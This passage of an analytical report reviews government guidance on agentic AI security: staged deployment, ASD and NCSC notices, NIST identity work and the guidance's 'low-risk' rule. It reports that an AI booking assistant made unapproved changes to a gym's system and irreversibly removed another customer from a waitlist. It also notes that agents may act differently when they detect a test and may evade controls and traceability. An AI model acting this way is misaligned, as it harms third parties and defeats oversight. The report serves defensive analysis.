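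Staged deployment depends on evaluation to show when an agent is ready for more access, a weakness the agencies partly acknowledge. They write that agents may behave differently when they detect a test, and that gaps in current methods make reliable validation of their security "nearly impossible". Months without an incident are some evidence that an agent is safe at its current level of access, but much weaker evidence about the next level, where it will have powers it has never used. The protection comes mostly from limiting access at the start, so it shrinks as access grows.

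Appendix A sets an even harder condition, telling organisations to use only components that the owner "fully understands", including their possible external effects. Taken literally, this would rule out every language model, since the same agencies describe agents' decisions as opaque. The NCSC's condition is more practical. Greenberg's article on its May guidance quotes it as saying that an agent isn't ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain the agent's *actions*.

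### Official advice since May

Australia issued two notices in response to specific incidents. On 24 July, ASD (2026), the directorate that includes the ACSC, responded to the Hugging Face breach with eight controls: minimal permissions, human approval for high-impact actions, monitoring, logging, adversarial testing, checks on third-party tools, gradual deployment and isolation. These largely repeat the joint guidance. ASD also stressed that the breach did not reflect normal use.

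The second incident did involve normal use. On 11 August, ASD (2026) discussed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that someone had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. ASD advised individuals to keep a person in the loop, especially where an agent's actions could affect others, and advised online services to expect agents to find and exploit their flaws.

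The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, and is still preparing the formal guidance that will replace it. The interim advice includes a few measures that the May document lacks. An agent can lose earlier instructions during a long task when its software compresses the conversation, so operators may need to repeat critical limits. The NCSC also wants organisations to make it easy for outsiders to tell whose agents are behind the traffic they see, for example by using internet addresses that anyone can trace to their owner. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI's agents sooner if their traffic had been traceable in this way, though agents that were evading controls might not have kept it traceable.

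NIST's work on standards is less advanced. In February it issued a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. A post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. Slides from NIST (2026) also list "control overlays" for securing AI systems among its cybersecurity projects.

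None of these documents binds a private company. NSA only encourages organisations to adopt the joint guidance, and the ten US practices from October are voluntary. An addition to the Australian government's AI technical standard, published by its Digital Transformation Agency, comes closest to a rule. It covers approvals, evaluation, monitoring and shutdown for government bodies that use agents, but the agency presents it as best practice. It suggests that people watch agents and intervene when needed, and also calls for defined approval points in agents' workflows. A company could still require its suppliers to adopt any of these controls by writing them into a contract.

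### Cost and the "low-risk" rule

The joint guidance contains dozens of recommendations, without cost estimates or an order of priority. A large bank may already have most of the necessary identity systems, but a company with 30 employees probably doesn't and would struggle to run a registry of agents, several independent monitors and a regular red team. NIST points out that established standards already support short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials, so companies can often buy these controls instead of building them. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords with consumer agents unless the secure option is also the easy one.

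Some of the most useful measures need no new software, such as removing a production password from a developer's laptop or taking away an agent's permission to send email. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since an organisation may be able to simplify or drop the process instead. They tell organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, which may be hard to accept for a company that bought agents to save time.

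In the introduction, the agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This rule is hard to reconcile with practice. Both the introduction and CISA's (2026) announcement of the guidance observe that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. Many of the recommended controls, such as temporary credentials for privileged actions, would hardly be needed if everyone followed the rule.

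The rule can be read as advice about where to start. In their conclusion, the agencies recommend beginning with low-risk tasks, and in its July notice ASD expects organisations to expand from there. But the introduction makes no allowance for expansion, so a security team could cite the same document to forbid a coding agent or to approve one with controls.

The rule also relies on an organisation being able to judge risk from the task. Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, yet the assistant altered another company's system to a stranger's disadvantage. Fixing a failing test sounds equally harmless, but it becomes risky if the agent can read the keys to a live database. An organisation that applies the rule has to assess everything the agent can reach while it works, including systems it doesn't need for the task.
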